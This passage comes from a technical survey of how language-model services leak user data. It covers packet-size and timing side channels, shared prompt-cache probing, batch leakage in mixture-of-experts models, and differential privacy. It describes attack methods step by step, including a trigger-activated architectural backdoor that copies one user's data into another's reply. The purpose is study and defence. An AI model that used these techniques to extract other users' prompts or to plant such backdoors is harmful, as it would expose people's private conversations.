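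Such an attack needs regular updating. Carlini and Nasr trained a classifier to tell two requests to GPT-3.5 apart, and about a month later its accuracy suddenly fell to the level of random guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. The same attack on Anthropic's Claude models worked throughout the month.

An attacker who can also add text to the prompt can extract specific details. In an experiment with open models, the prompt contained a secret number, and the attacker could add a question but not read the reply. The attack needs a question that the large model answers correctly and the small one does not. For example, the small model always answered "no" to "When looking at that number, is X the initial digit?" If the right answer is "no", the large model accepts the small model's guess and the second token arrives quickly. If it is "yes", the large model rejects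 the guess and the second token takes longer. The researchers' first question revealed whether a digit was right 56% of the time. After they had a chatbot rephrase it repeatedly, the best version worked 97% of the time.

### Fifty medical questions

Timing is noisy because networks and servers slow down for many reasons. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used packet sizes instead. If a service sends all the tokens from one run in one packet, that packet is larger when the large model accepts more guesses.

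The researchers imagined a medical chatbot that answers 50 known questions. The attacker sends each question up to 30 times, records the sequence of packet sizes and trains a classifier on the recordings. The researchers tested four ways of guessing upcoming tokens. Temperature controls how much randomness the model uses when it picks each token, so a higher temperature makes the replies vary more.

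| Method | Source of the guesses | Correct at temperature 0.3 | Correct at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A store of earlier conversations | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Phrases saved while writing the reply | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The large model's own representations | 77.6% | 24.0% |
| Guessing | | 2% | 2% |

The researchers tested EAGLE on a server more than 1,500 miles away. At the lower temperature, an attack that used only packet timing was right 14.4% of the time, and 6.4% when the researchers simulated a busy server. Changes in load did not affect the attack that used packet sizes.

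These results assume the attacker has recorded the exact question. When the researchers reworded the questions after training the classifier, accuracy fell to at most 40% for REST, 20% for BiLD and 18.8% for LADE. In another test, they trained it on questions about the symptoms of 50 common diseases and counted a prediction as correct if the predicted disease had symptoms similar to the real one's. It was right 23–36% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. An eavesdropper could therefore learn something about a patient's illness, but would often be wrong.

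The REST method can also expose the contents of its store, which a service may fill with private conversations. When several tokens arrive together, the user knows that the store contains that sequence. As with the output filters that leak private keys, the secret is stored outside the model. Wei and colleagues collected about 200,000 different sequences in three hours from a store of 120,000 conversations by repeatedly asking the model to continue phrases they had already found. They recommend using only public text in such stores.

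### Encryption hides the words but not their length

Chatbots usually stream their replies, which means they send each piece of text as soon as the model has written it. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic, scrambles each piece but adds only a fixed number of bytes $C$:

$$\text{size of encrypted piece}=\text{size of text}+C.$$

If each packet carries one token, an eavesdropper can subtract $C$ from its size to get the token's length. For the tokens "The", "rash", "may" and "spread", the lengths are 3, 4, 3 and 6. Many other phrases have the same pattern, but few are likely in a chatbot's reply. In 2024, Roy Weiss and two co-authors trained a language model to turn such sequences back into sentences. Wei and colleagues report that it reconstructed about 27% of the replies. Cloudflare, which runs AI services and other internet infrastructure, responded by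 adding text of random length to each token.

The original attack needs the length of each token, so it fails when a service puts several tokens in each packet. But an eavesdropper does not need to reconstruct any words to learn the topic.

### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations with 28 commercial language models about one topic, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each version to every model 100 times. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website. They recorded the size and timing of the encrypted packets. They then trained classifiers on 80 versions and tested them on the other 20.

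Each attack's score is the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the target topic, and recall is the share of conversations about that topic that the attack flags. A perfect attack scores 100%. The best attack scored at least 98% on 13 of the 28 models, and its lowest score was 71%, on one of Amazon's models. For most models, packet sizes alone worked about as well as sizes and timing together.

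A real eavesdropper would see far fewer conversations about money laundering than the test contained, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a case with 10,000 other conversations for each one on that topic. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision when the attack caught 5–20% of the money-laundering conversations. For eight of these models, projected precision was still 100% when the attack caught half of them.

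The projection multiplies the false alarms in the test by a large factor. If $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the share of other conversations that the attack wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r}{r+10{,}000f}.$$

Precision is 100% only when $f$ is zero, and the test was too small to show that $f$ was zero. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected precision was 100% at 20% recall but only 10.5% at 50% recall. The formula gives 10.5% for a single false alarm among about 2,340 other conversations, a fifth of the Quora questions. A projected precision of 100% therefore seems to mean that the attack raised no false alarms in a sample of about that size.

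A sample of 2,340 conversations is too small to rule out a harmful error rate. If the attack wrongly flagged one conversation in 2,000, a sample that size would still contain no false alarms about 30% of the time. At a recall of 20%, the eavesdropper would wrongly flag about 25 conversations for every one flagged correctly, a precision of about 4%. Microsoft acknowledges in *Whisper Leak* (2025), its blog post about the study, that the estimates are projections, limited by the volume and variety of the data.

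The choice of questions probably also made the task easier. Nearly all of the 100 versions ask whether money laundering is illegal, so the replies should be similar, whereas conversations about political protest would vary much more. The comparison questions covered general subjects, so the test does not show whether the attack can tell money laundering from a closely related topic such as tax fraud.

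McDonald and Bar Or argue that a real attacker could do better than they did. Their attack on one model improved steadily as they collected more training data, up to about 121,000 conversations. They used only single questions, but an eavesdropper could combine evidence from a longer conversation or from several by the same person. The study shows convincingly that packet patterns depend on the topic, but its figures for mass surveillance are much less certain.

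### What it costs to hide the pattern

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was both highly vulnerable and hard to protect:

| Defence | Attack score before → after | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding: add text of random length to each token | 97.5% → 92.9% | More data to send |
| Token batching: send five tokens at a time | 98.2% → 94.8% | Text appears in bursts, with short delays |
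| Packet injection: send fake packets at random times | 98.1% → 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

None of the three defenses removed the leak. Batching worked much better for most of the other models tested, and the researchers conclude that sending tokens in groups of five or more removes most of the risk. But some services that already grouped tokens were still vulnerable. Alibaba's Qwen models sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and the attack's projected precision against them was 100% at 20% recall.

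Padding every packet to the same size gives stronger protection. In Wei and colleagues' tests, it made their attack no better than guessing, but packets carried 230 times as much data, not counting the formatting around each token. Adding up to 48 random bytes instead multiplied the data by five to eight. At a temperature of 0.8, this brought the attacks on LADE and BiLD close to guessing, but the attack on REST was still right about 30% of the time.

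Services can hide timing by sending one token at fixed intervals, or an empty message when no token is ready. Carlini and Nasr calculated that an interval of 10 milliseconds would add almost no delay but use 50–300% more bandwidth. An interval of 80 milliseconds would use less than 10% more and delay each token by 4–13 milliseconds on average. By comparison, similar defences for web browsing need more than 100% extra bandwidth, according to *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026).

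Sending packets at fixed intervals does not hide the length of a reply. McDonald and Bar Or review 2024 work by Tianchen Zhang and two co-authors, which showed that the number of tokens in a reply can reveal the language of a translation. A service could hide the length by padding every reply until it is as long as the longest one, but this would be wasteful.

Defences that change the model's calculation instead of the packets can make its answers worse. Sparse attention, for example, saves computation by using only the earlier tokens that the model scores as important, so the choice of tokens depends on the text. *SparLeak* (2026) tested a defence that replaces some of the chosen tokens at random. Replacing 30% of them reduced the leak, but one model's score for how closely its answers matched the reference answers fell from 0.48 to 0.16.

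### What providers have deployed

McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025 and collected all their results before any fixes. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, for the models it hosts on its Azure cloud service. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral add text of random length to their streamed replies. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied. Microsoft says its tests show that the Azure fix weakens the attack enough that the company no longer considers it a practical risk. The table above is consistent with that view, because a score of 92.9% on a balanced test could still mean many false alarms when the topic is rare. But McDonald and Bar Or warn that better attacks could make the risk practical.

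A provider's protections may not cover people who use another company's chatbot built on the same model. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of running such services and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. A company that builds its own chatbot receives the model's text through a programming interface (API), then usually streams it to the user one token at a time. This second connection exposes the length of each token, even if the provider grouped or padded the tokens on the first.

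Zhang and colleagues measured this by guessing which of ten topics a medical or legal question was about, where chance would give 10%:

| Service | Protection | Medical questions | Legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | None | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's API | Groups of one to three tokens | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o through OpenAI's API | Groups of about two tokens | 73.0% | 80.7% |
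| A separate chatbot built on GPT-4o | None between chatbot and user | 92.0% | 89.2% |

The GPT-4o measurements may predate the padding OpenAI introduced in August 2025. The results in the last row would probably be similar today, because OpenAI's padding does not protect the chatbot's own connection to its user.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to recover whole conversations. Their attacker first uses the same service and stores conversations along with their traffic patterns. The attacker then finds the stored conversations whose patterns are most similar to the target's, and a language model drafts replies that resemble them and fit the observed token lengths. They report an average success rate of 95%, but they count a recovery as successful if it is at least 50% similar in meaning to the original. Their questions came from structured datasets, and many required choosing from a list of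 diseases, so free conversation would probably be harder to recover.

In September 2026, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) published a larger test, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, for which they recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models. They used packet sizes and timing to identify which of six kinds of request a user had sent, such as a request for a summary or for code. They were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. They also recorded teams of AI agents working together, and could often tell what kind of task a team was doing from the traffic of only one agent. They ran freely downloadable models on their own server and found that the leak persists in unprotected systems, but they did not test whether the fixes that commercial providers introduced in 2025 still work.

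## How can one user's request affect what another user observes?

AI services save computing power by reusing work across customers and by processing several customers' requests together. Both practices can make what one customer observes depend on what another has sent. A customer may therefore be able to learn about another's requests by sending ordinary requests and watching the replies, without intercepting the other's network traffic.

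### What a prompt cache stores

A language model must process the whole prompt before it writes its first token. In each layer, a step called attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. Attention uses two lists of numbers that the model computes for every token, called its key and its value. These depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that open with the same 4,750 tokens have the same keys and values for those tokens.

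A prompt cache stores these lists. When a new prompt begins with the same text as a stored one, the service loads the lists for the shared part and computes only the rest. The answer stays the same, but its first token arrives sooner. If all customers share one cache, a fast first token suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

Suppose a company fears that a rival has obtained its draft contract, so it sends the draft to the AI service that the rival uses. If the first token comes back unusually fast, some other customer has probably submitted the same draft recently. The company cannot tell which customer, and the test works only if the two prompts begin with the same long sequence of tokens.

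### The 2024 audit

Outsiders cannot read a provider's caching code, so Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested for sharing by experiment. The Stanford team used one account as the victim and another as the attacker, and compared two procedures:

1. To try for a match, the victim's account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, each a single token. The attacker's account then sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and records the time to the first token.
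2. To rule out a match, the attacker's account sends 5,000 new random letters and records the time.

The researchers collected 250 timings from each procedure, in random order. If the provider does not share cached prompts between the accounts, both sets of timings come from the same distribution. They checked this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between the two sets:

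$$D=\max_t\big[F_{\text{match}}(t)-F_{\text{new}}(t)\big].$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of replies whose first token arrived within time $t$. If 80% of the first set arrived within 0.3 seconds and 10% of the second did, $D$ would be at least 0.7. The team reported caching only if a gap as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. They tried a single account first, then two accounts in the same organisation, then accounts in different organisations.

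In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues found caching at 8 of 17 providers, and 7 of the 8 shared a cache between all users. The exception, Anthropic, shared cached prompts only within an organisation, as its documentation stated. OpenAI also limited sharing to an organisation for its chat model GPT-4o mini, but it shared an embedding model's cache between all customers. Prompts with the same beginning but different endings still matched in that cache, which is possible only if the model processes text from left to right, a detail OpenAI had not published.

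The team told the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. A negative result in this audit is weaker evidence than a positive one. For example, the team could not detect DeepSeek's prompt cache from timing, even though the token counts in DeepSeek's replies confirmed that it had one.

### From one match to a whole prompt

Gu and colleagues could not recover an unknown prompt token by token by testing possible openings. In this attack, the attacker sends the part already known with each possible next token, keeps the token that gets a fast reply, and repeats. One extra cached token saves too little time to detect reliably, and one wrong token spoils every later guess. Each test also caches the attacker's own guess, so a second measurement may be fast whatever the victim sent.

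*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) reports a more successful attack, which recovered 91.5% of tokens with about 119 queries per recovered token. Gu and colleagues object that the attack ran without network delays, relied on knowing what kind of prompt to expect, and needed a way to clear the cache between measurements.

A newer attack, OptiLeak, relies on the order in which replies return instead of small time differences. Some serving software first answers the waiting request with the longest cached opening. The attacker uses a language model to rank candidate continuations, sends up to 50 at once, starting with the likeliest, and watches the order of the replies. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran OptiLeak on their own server against three open models. It found the hidden token in 24–29% of cases with 100 guesses and in 68–82% with 10,000. These are laboratory results, and the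 attacker already knew the text before the hidden token.

### Gateways that merge their customers

By late 2025, the three providers that *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested directly (OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks) had stopped sharing caches between customers. But many people reach models through a gateway, a company that passes requests on to many providers. The gateway OpenRouter normally sends its customers' requests under its own account, so the provider treats them all as one customer and lets them share a cache.

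Fahey sent prompts from two OpenRouter accounts. The second account's requests matched what the first had sent every time at Groq and 4.8% of the time at OpenAI. Timings also showed sharing between the accounts at Fireworks. The sharing stopped when each account used its own provider key. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but Fahey says it did not respond after that.

Groq and OpenAI report in each reply how many prompt tokens came from the cache, so an attacker can see whether part of a prompt was cached without measuring response times. Fahey's timing test alone would have missed the cache sharing at Groq.

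In August 2026, Sun, Cai and colleagues used these counts in a larger study, *KeyPooling*. In their four-request test, Alice's account sends a new random prompt, Bob's sends the same prompt, Alice's sends it again, and Bob's sends an unrelated one. If the counts of cached tokens are zero, high, high and zero, Bob's request matched a prompt that only Alice had sent before. On OpenRouter, 12 of the 28 model listings they tested showed this pattern, and those 12 carried about a third of the eligible traffic. All five open-source gateway programs they tested also let customers read each other's cache entries when the customers shared one provider account.

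On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive positions of a text they had planted. The text carried 16 bits in all, equivalent to choosing correctly among four candidates eight times in a row. This shows that step-by-step recovery can work on a live service, though it falls far short of reading a stranger's email.

AI coding assistants make such attacks easier to set up. Their requests begin with long public instructions and tool descriptions, followed by the user's private text. All 17 of the public openings that Sun and colleagues examined were longer than 1,024 tokens, a common minimum for caching. An attacker can copy the public part, then start guessing the private text that follows.

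This leak is an ordinary isolation fault, like the one behind the ChatGPT outage of March 2023, when a shared pool of connections mixed up users' data. The model's weights play no part in it, and an engineer can find it by tracing a customer's identity from one program to the next. The fix is also ordinary but may take some work. Anthropic separates caches by workspace and allows an organisation at most 100 workspaces, so a gateway with more customers than that has to mark each customer's requests with an identifier that the cache takes into account.

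### Heavy load hides the timing

Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, measured when the timing signal is strong enough to use. The timing gap between matching and new prompts grew with the length of the shared opening and the size of the model, and shrank on faster chips. It also shrank as the server received more requests per second, because queueing time outweighed the time saved by the cache. On a busy server, replies to the two kinds of prompt were almost impossible to tell apart.

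A provider would be unwise to rely on heavy load for protection. An attacker can wait for a quieter time if the cached text lasts that long. Heavy load also doesn't change the reported token counts, and OptiLeak uses the order of replies, not their speed.

### What each defence guarantees

The simplest defence is a separate cache for each user, so that a request can match only what the same user has sent. Gu and colleagues recommend it and expect little loss of speed, since different users rarely send prompts with the same long opening. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that rates of reuse between users were 9%, 25% and 63% in three public collections of prompts, which gives reason to doubt that the loss would be small.

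Much of the overlap between customers' requests may be public. In a simulation, Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests, sharing public instructions between customers and separating everything after them. This kept most of the savings from sharing and raised costs by only 1.7–2.5%.

A cache salt is a value that the server mixes into its cache lookup, so that two prompts match only if they carry the same salt. An operator can give every customer a different salt, or give one salt to colleagues who trust each other. The widely used server program vLLM has offered salts since version 0.9, according to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026). Pennas and colleagues note that vLLM still shares its cache between all users unless the operator turns salts on.

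Other defences try to preserve more sharing. SafeKV, by Chu and colleagues, treats every new entry as private and shares it only if rules and language models find nothing sensitive in it. Pennas and colleagues found that SafeKV misses hints such as "I pick up insulin weekly".

CacheSolidarity, the system built by Pennas and colleagues, flags an opening when a second user reuses it, regardless of what the text means. After that, a user who reaches the flagged point cannot match anything that another user stored beyond it. Pennas and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for this design. If two caches differ only in other users' data, an attacker sees the same sequence of matches and misses from both. The proof does not cover a secret in the very first stored block, or an attacker who guesses correctly before anyone has triggered the flag.

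Yan and Zhang's Mirage keeps the cache shared but delays some replies. It counts how many different continuations a user tries after a sensitive opening. After the first, it holds back each reply until even a request with no match in the cache would probably have finished.

| Defence | What it guarantees | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each user | No request can match another user's text | First token 2–9% later on a 13-billion-weight model and 8–39% later on a 70-billion one; 44–46% later in another test |
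| Different salt for each user | The same, if every request carries the right salt | 44–46% later |
| SafeKV | Protects text its classifiers recognise, about 97% of sensitive prompts in one test | Up to 41% less added delay than separate caches |
| CacheSolidarity | Noninterference with two exceptions; about 96% of sensitive prompts in the same test | Within 5–10% of full sharing |
| Mirage | After one free guess, timing reveals almost nothing | Within 1.5% of full sharing on public prompts; from 150 to 418 milliseconds for an opening under attack |

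Chu and colleagues measured the range for separate caches and the speed of SafeKV. Pennas and colleagues measured the two protection rates and the speed of CacheSolidarity, and Yan and Zhang measured the rest. Each team compared its own system with competing ones. Pennas and colleagues rebuilt SafeKV from its description because the code was not public. The speed figures also depend heavily on how much the test prompts overlapped.

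The defenses differ more clearly in their guarantees than in their speed. Mirage does not cover token counts, so it would hide little on a service that reports them. SafeKV and CacheSolidarity each leave 3–4% of sensitive prompts exposed, and Pennas and colleagues accept that a service needing absolute security requires full isolation. On this evidence, separate caches with shared public instructions look like the best choice for medical or legal work.

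### Caches that match by meaning

Some services also keep a semantic cache, which stores whole answers and returns one when an embedding model rates a new question as similar enough to an old one. Returning a stored answer takes milliseconds. In Yan and Zhang's tests, writing a new one took up to about 450 milliseconds longer. An attacker could use this difference to tell 99% of the time whether somebody had asked about a given medical topic, compared with 50% for guessing.

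The learned component plays a larger part in this leak because the embedding model's weights determine which questions count as the same. Nobody can list in advance which questions will match. A separate cache for each user would still stop the leak between users, whatever the weights.

### When users share a batch

Services usually run several users' requests through a model together, as a batch. In an ordinary network, each request's calculation stays separate, so the other requests in the batch do not change the answer. Some mixture-of-experts models are an exception. Their layers contain several smaller networks, called experts, and a learned gate that scores how well each token suits each expert.

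Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, studied a design called expert-choice routing. Each expert looks at all the tokens in the batch and takes the ones with the highest scores, up to a fixed capacity

$$K=\frac{B\times L\times\gamma}{N},$$

where $B$ is the number of messages, $L$ their length in tokens, $N$ the number of experts and $\gamma$ the average number of experts per token. A token that no expert takes skips that step, which slightly changes the model's output.

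A small batch shows how this leaks text. Suppose there are three messages of four tokens, six experts and $\gamma=1$, so each expert takes two tokens. The victim's message is "bear", with one token per letter. The attacker knows that it starts with "be" and sends "be" followed by a guess at the third letter. The attacker also sends a third message containing a token with a score of 0.9 for one expert, which fills one of that expert's two places.

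The victim's "a" and the attacker's guess now compete for the other place. After "be", this expert scores "d" at 0.7, "a" at 0.6, "s" at 0.4 and all remaining tokens lower. If two tokens tie, the one that comes first in the batch gets priority.

| Attacker's guess | Who gets the place if the attacker's message comes first | Who gets it if the victim's message comes first |
|---|---|---|
| d (0.7) | Attacker | Attacker |
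| s (0.4) | Victim | Victim |
| a (0.6) | Attacker | Victim |

A token's score depends only on that token and the ones before it in its message, so a correct guess gets exactly the same score as the victim's letter. The attacker sends the batch twice, once in each order, and checks the output for their own message to see whether the guess lost its place, which happens only if the guess is correct.

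Yona and colleagues tested the attack on the first two layers of the open model Mixtral, after switching it to expert-choice routing and rounding some of its numbers to make ties reliable. They recovered 4,833 of the 4,838 letters in 1,000 common English words, using about 100 queries per letter.

The experiment allowed only 27 characters. The number of queries grows in proportion to the vocabulary, so an attacker who tried a full vocabulary of 32,000 tokens in order would need more than a thousand times as many. The attacker also has to simulate the possible routes on a private copy of the model to work out which experts handled the guessed token. With two layers of eight experts there are up to 65,536 routes, and each further layer multiplies the number by 256.

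The attack also assumes that the attacker has the model's weights, can choose each message's position in the batch, and can keep the victim's message in the batch across repeated queries. Yona and colleagues judged it infeasible against real systems at the time, though they expected later work to make it more efficient.

This leak is only partly learned. The gate's trained weights determine which tokens compete, but different users' tokens compete with each other because an ordinary programmed rule picks the top tokens from the whole batch. Yona and colleagues recommend keeping different users' data independent within a batch, which removes the leak whatever the gate has learned. Randomly changing the batch order or the experts' capacity would also disrupt the attack.

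### Backdoors and accidental mixing

An attacker who can edit a model's computation can deliberately make one user's request leak into another's. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) added a few operations to open language models. These check whether a message begins with a secret trigger and, if so, copy numbers from one user's place in the batch to another's. The attacker can then receive the victim's reply or replace it. A third version, designed to make the model repeat the victim's question in its answer, succeeded in 93–100% of trials on three models with the best choice of layer.

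The copying needs no training because it is an explicit flow that somebody inserted into the program. An attacker would have trouble targeting a particular person, because the service decides who shares a batch. Küchler and colleagues think the main risk comes from third parties who convert popular models to other formats and share them online.

They also built a checker that looks for such flows before the model runs. It labels each user's input with a number and follows the labels through every operation. For each value, it stores only the smallest and largest labels among the inputs that could have influenced it. If users 3 and 7 both affect a value, the stored labels are 3 and 7, and the checker reports mixing because they differ. The model's weights get a neutral label, so the checker avoids the label creep that made the word counter unusable but cannot detect leaks of training records.

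Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It proved 361 free of mixing for the input sizes tested, found mixing in 269, and reached neither result for the rest. The analysis needs fixed input sizes and a rule for every operation in the model.

None of the 269 models appears to have been sabotaged. All of them used dynamic quantisation, which saves memory by rounding numbers to 256 evenly spaced levels between the smallest and largest values present, and they took those two values from the whole batch. If the batch's values range from 0 to 2.55, the levels are 0.01 apart and 0.34 stays 0.34. If another user's request raises the maximum to 25.5, the levels are 0.1 apart and 0.34 becomes 0.3. Küchler and colleagues think this would be hard to exploit, and a developer could remove the leak by computing the range separately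 for each user.

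## What does differential privacy guarantee, and where does it stop?

Most of the defences described so far block one kind of attack, and a better attack may get past them. Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about one record from a trained model, whatever else the attacker already knows. It adds randomness to training so that a model trained with the record is hard to tell apart from one trained without it.

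### The definition

McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, use the standard definition. A randomised training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and for any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

The guarantee holds whichever dataset contains the record. If $\delta$ is zero, adding or removing the record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ is also zero, the record has no effect on the probability of any result, which is noninterference for that record.

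Suppose $\delta$ is zero and an attacker thinks a record is equally likely to be in or out of the training data. Studying the model can multiply those odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the attacker's certainty can't exceed $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. The table shows this limit, the limit for an attacker who initially thinks membership is 1% likely, and the largest share of members any attack can identify while wrongly flagging one non-member in 1,000.

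| $\varepsilon$ | Certainty, starting from 50% | Certainty, starting from 1% | Members identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 98% | 36% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 99.97% |

Against a model trained without protection, LiRA identified 8.4% of the members of an image collection at that false-positive rate. Differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 2$ rules out such a result, but with $\varepsilon = 8$ it allows almost any true-positive rate.

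These figures are upper limits on how well an attack can do, and real attacks usually do much worse. Wutschitz and colleagues note that in theory only epsilon values up to about 1 offer meaningful protection, although values up to 10 have stopped known attacks in practice. Google's keyboard team calls 10 reasonable and 1 strong. A developer who chooses a value near 10 is therefore relying more on evidence from past attacks than on the mathematical limit.

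The $\delta$ allows for rare failures. A procedure that published each record in full with probability $\delta$, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon=0$. With a million records and a $\delta$ of one in 100,000, it would publish about ten of them. Developers therefore choose a $\delta$ much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the dataset.

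### Clipping gradients and adding noise

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent that Martín Abadi and co-authors published in 2016. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of being in it.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record. Ordinary training needs only their total.
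3. Clip each gradient. If it is longer than a fixed limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ to each number in the total.
5. Divide by the batch size and adjust the weights.
6. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total.

In the one-weight model from the first section, the first record had a gradient of −16, which clipping with $C=1$ reduces to −1. If the record's correct answer had been 7 instead of 6, the gradient would have been −20, which clipping also reduces to −1, so this step hides the difference between the two answers. Removing the record would still change the total by 1, but noise with a standard deviation of 5 makes that change hard to detect.

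A pattern that many records share survives the noise. If 1,000 records each contribute −1, their total is −1,000, and noise of 5 barely changes it. This is why private training needs very large batches.

The batches must also be random. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion weights that Google trained with DP-SGD. The noise in each step had a standard deviation of only 0.61 times the clipping limit, which would hide a single record poorly if an attacker knew which step used it. But each batch contained about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, drawn from a collection of 13 trillion tokens. By that count, a given sequence had about a one in 25,000 chance of being in any one batch and took part in about four of the 100,000 steps, and an attacker doesn't know which ones.

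### How the costs add up

If two released models trained on the same records each have an $\varepsilon$ of 1, someone who has both can learn as much as an $\varepsilon$ of 2 allows, because the two factors of $e^1$ multiply to $e^2$. This rule covers the attack that compares two snapshots of a model, as long as the developer trained both privately and counts both toward the total $\varepsilon$.

Adding up $\varepsilon$ over many small steps overstates the total privacy loss, so developers often add up a related quantity called zCDP, written $\rho$, and convert the total to $\varepsilon$ at the end. Since $\varepsilon$ grows roughly with the square root of $\rho$, taking four times as many similar steps a little more than doubles $\varepsilon$. McMahan and colleagues report an $\varepsilon$ of 3.93 for a $\rho$ of 0.20, and 9.29 for a $\rho$ of 0.94.

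Repeated updates use up the privacy budget, the total privacy loss a developer has decided to allow. Wutschitz and colleagues point out that once the budget is used up, the developer has to stop using the old data, accept a weaker guarantee or train on different people's data. Saving some of the budget for later updates means adding more noise now.

Restarting a crashed training run can weaken its privacy guarantee. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe how a Google training system prevents this. Suppose a training program publishes a noisy copy of the model every ten rounds. If an operator could repeat a published round, they would get a second copy with fresh noise, and averaging the two would cancel some of the noise. If the program failed in round 206, the system would let it resume from rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier.

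Choosing training settings can also leak data. If a developer tries 20 learning rates on the private data and releases only the best model, the choice of model depends on that data too. Nicolas Papernot and Thomas Steinke showed in 2021 that settings chosen from unprotected runs can reveal private information. They also showed that when a developer privately tries a random number of settings and releases only the best result, the total privacy loss is far smaller than the sum of the losses from every run. Xu and Zhang (2024) report in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* that Google's keyboard team avoids much of the problem by finding its noise settings in simulations on public data.

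### Is "public" text public?

Many developers pretrain a model on web text without protection and use differential privacy only when they fine-tune it on private data. This makes the private stage much more accurate, because the model has already learned the language. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data.

*VaultGemma*, citing a 2024 paper by Florian Tramèr and co-authors, argues that calling a model private can create a false sense of security when only its fine-tuning was differentially private. The model may have memorised personal details from the web during pretraining, and private fine-tuning doesn't erase them. Anyone who downloads the weights can try to extract those details.

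The argument that anybody could already find this text online is reasonable for an encyclopedia article, but much weaker for a home address that somebody else posted or a page that its author has since deleted. Developers can also remove personal details before training, as Google did for some kinds of data in VaultGemma's collection, but this protects only what the filters recognise. They can also pretrain with differential privacy as well, which is why Google built VaultGemma.

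Pretraining can also undermine the guarantee for fine-tuning data, because the model may have already trained on the same text without protection. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, avoided this by fine-tuning an older model, whose pretraining data are public, on Wikipedia articles written after those data were collected. A company that fine-tunes a commercial model usually can't check whether its data appeared in pretraining.

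VaultGemma itself has one unprotected part, its tokeniser, which Google took from its earlier models. The tokeniser's vocabulary therefore has no privacy guarantee.

### Ten copies of one record

The guarantee covers one unit of data, such as a record, a sequence of tokens or everything on one person's phone. If the unit is a record, removing one can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon}$. If the same record appears ten times, removing every copy can change it by a factor of up to $e^{10\varepsilon}$. For an attacker who starts from even odds on whether the record was in the data, the ten copies raise the maximum confidence that it was from 52% to 73% with $\varepsilon=0.1$, and from 73% to 99.995% with $\varepsilon=1$.

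VaultGemma's guarantee has an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2.0 and a $\delta$ of at most $1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, although most sources contributed a document fewer than three times. The guarantee applies to each copy separately. For a text that spans seven sequences, either because it was repeated or because Google split a long document, the general rule for groups allows an $\varepsilon$ of 14 and raises $\delta$ from about one in nine billion to about one in 8,000.

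Protecting each person's whole contribution avoids some of this, but the same secret may still appear in several people's data. If 30 employees discuss an unannounced project by email, removing one employee's messages leaves 29 other sources. Wutschitz and colleagues note that a company may not know which groups of its users share information.

### How deduplication can void the guarantee

Debenedetti and colleagues showed that removing duplicates before private training, which earlier researchers had recommended as an answer to this problem, can make the stated guarantee false.

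The attack uses the hub-and-spoke arrangement described earlier, with 256 planted images around one photograph from CIFAR-10. The filter keeps the planted images only if the photograph is absent, so removing that one photograph before filtering adds 256 images to the filtered collection.

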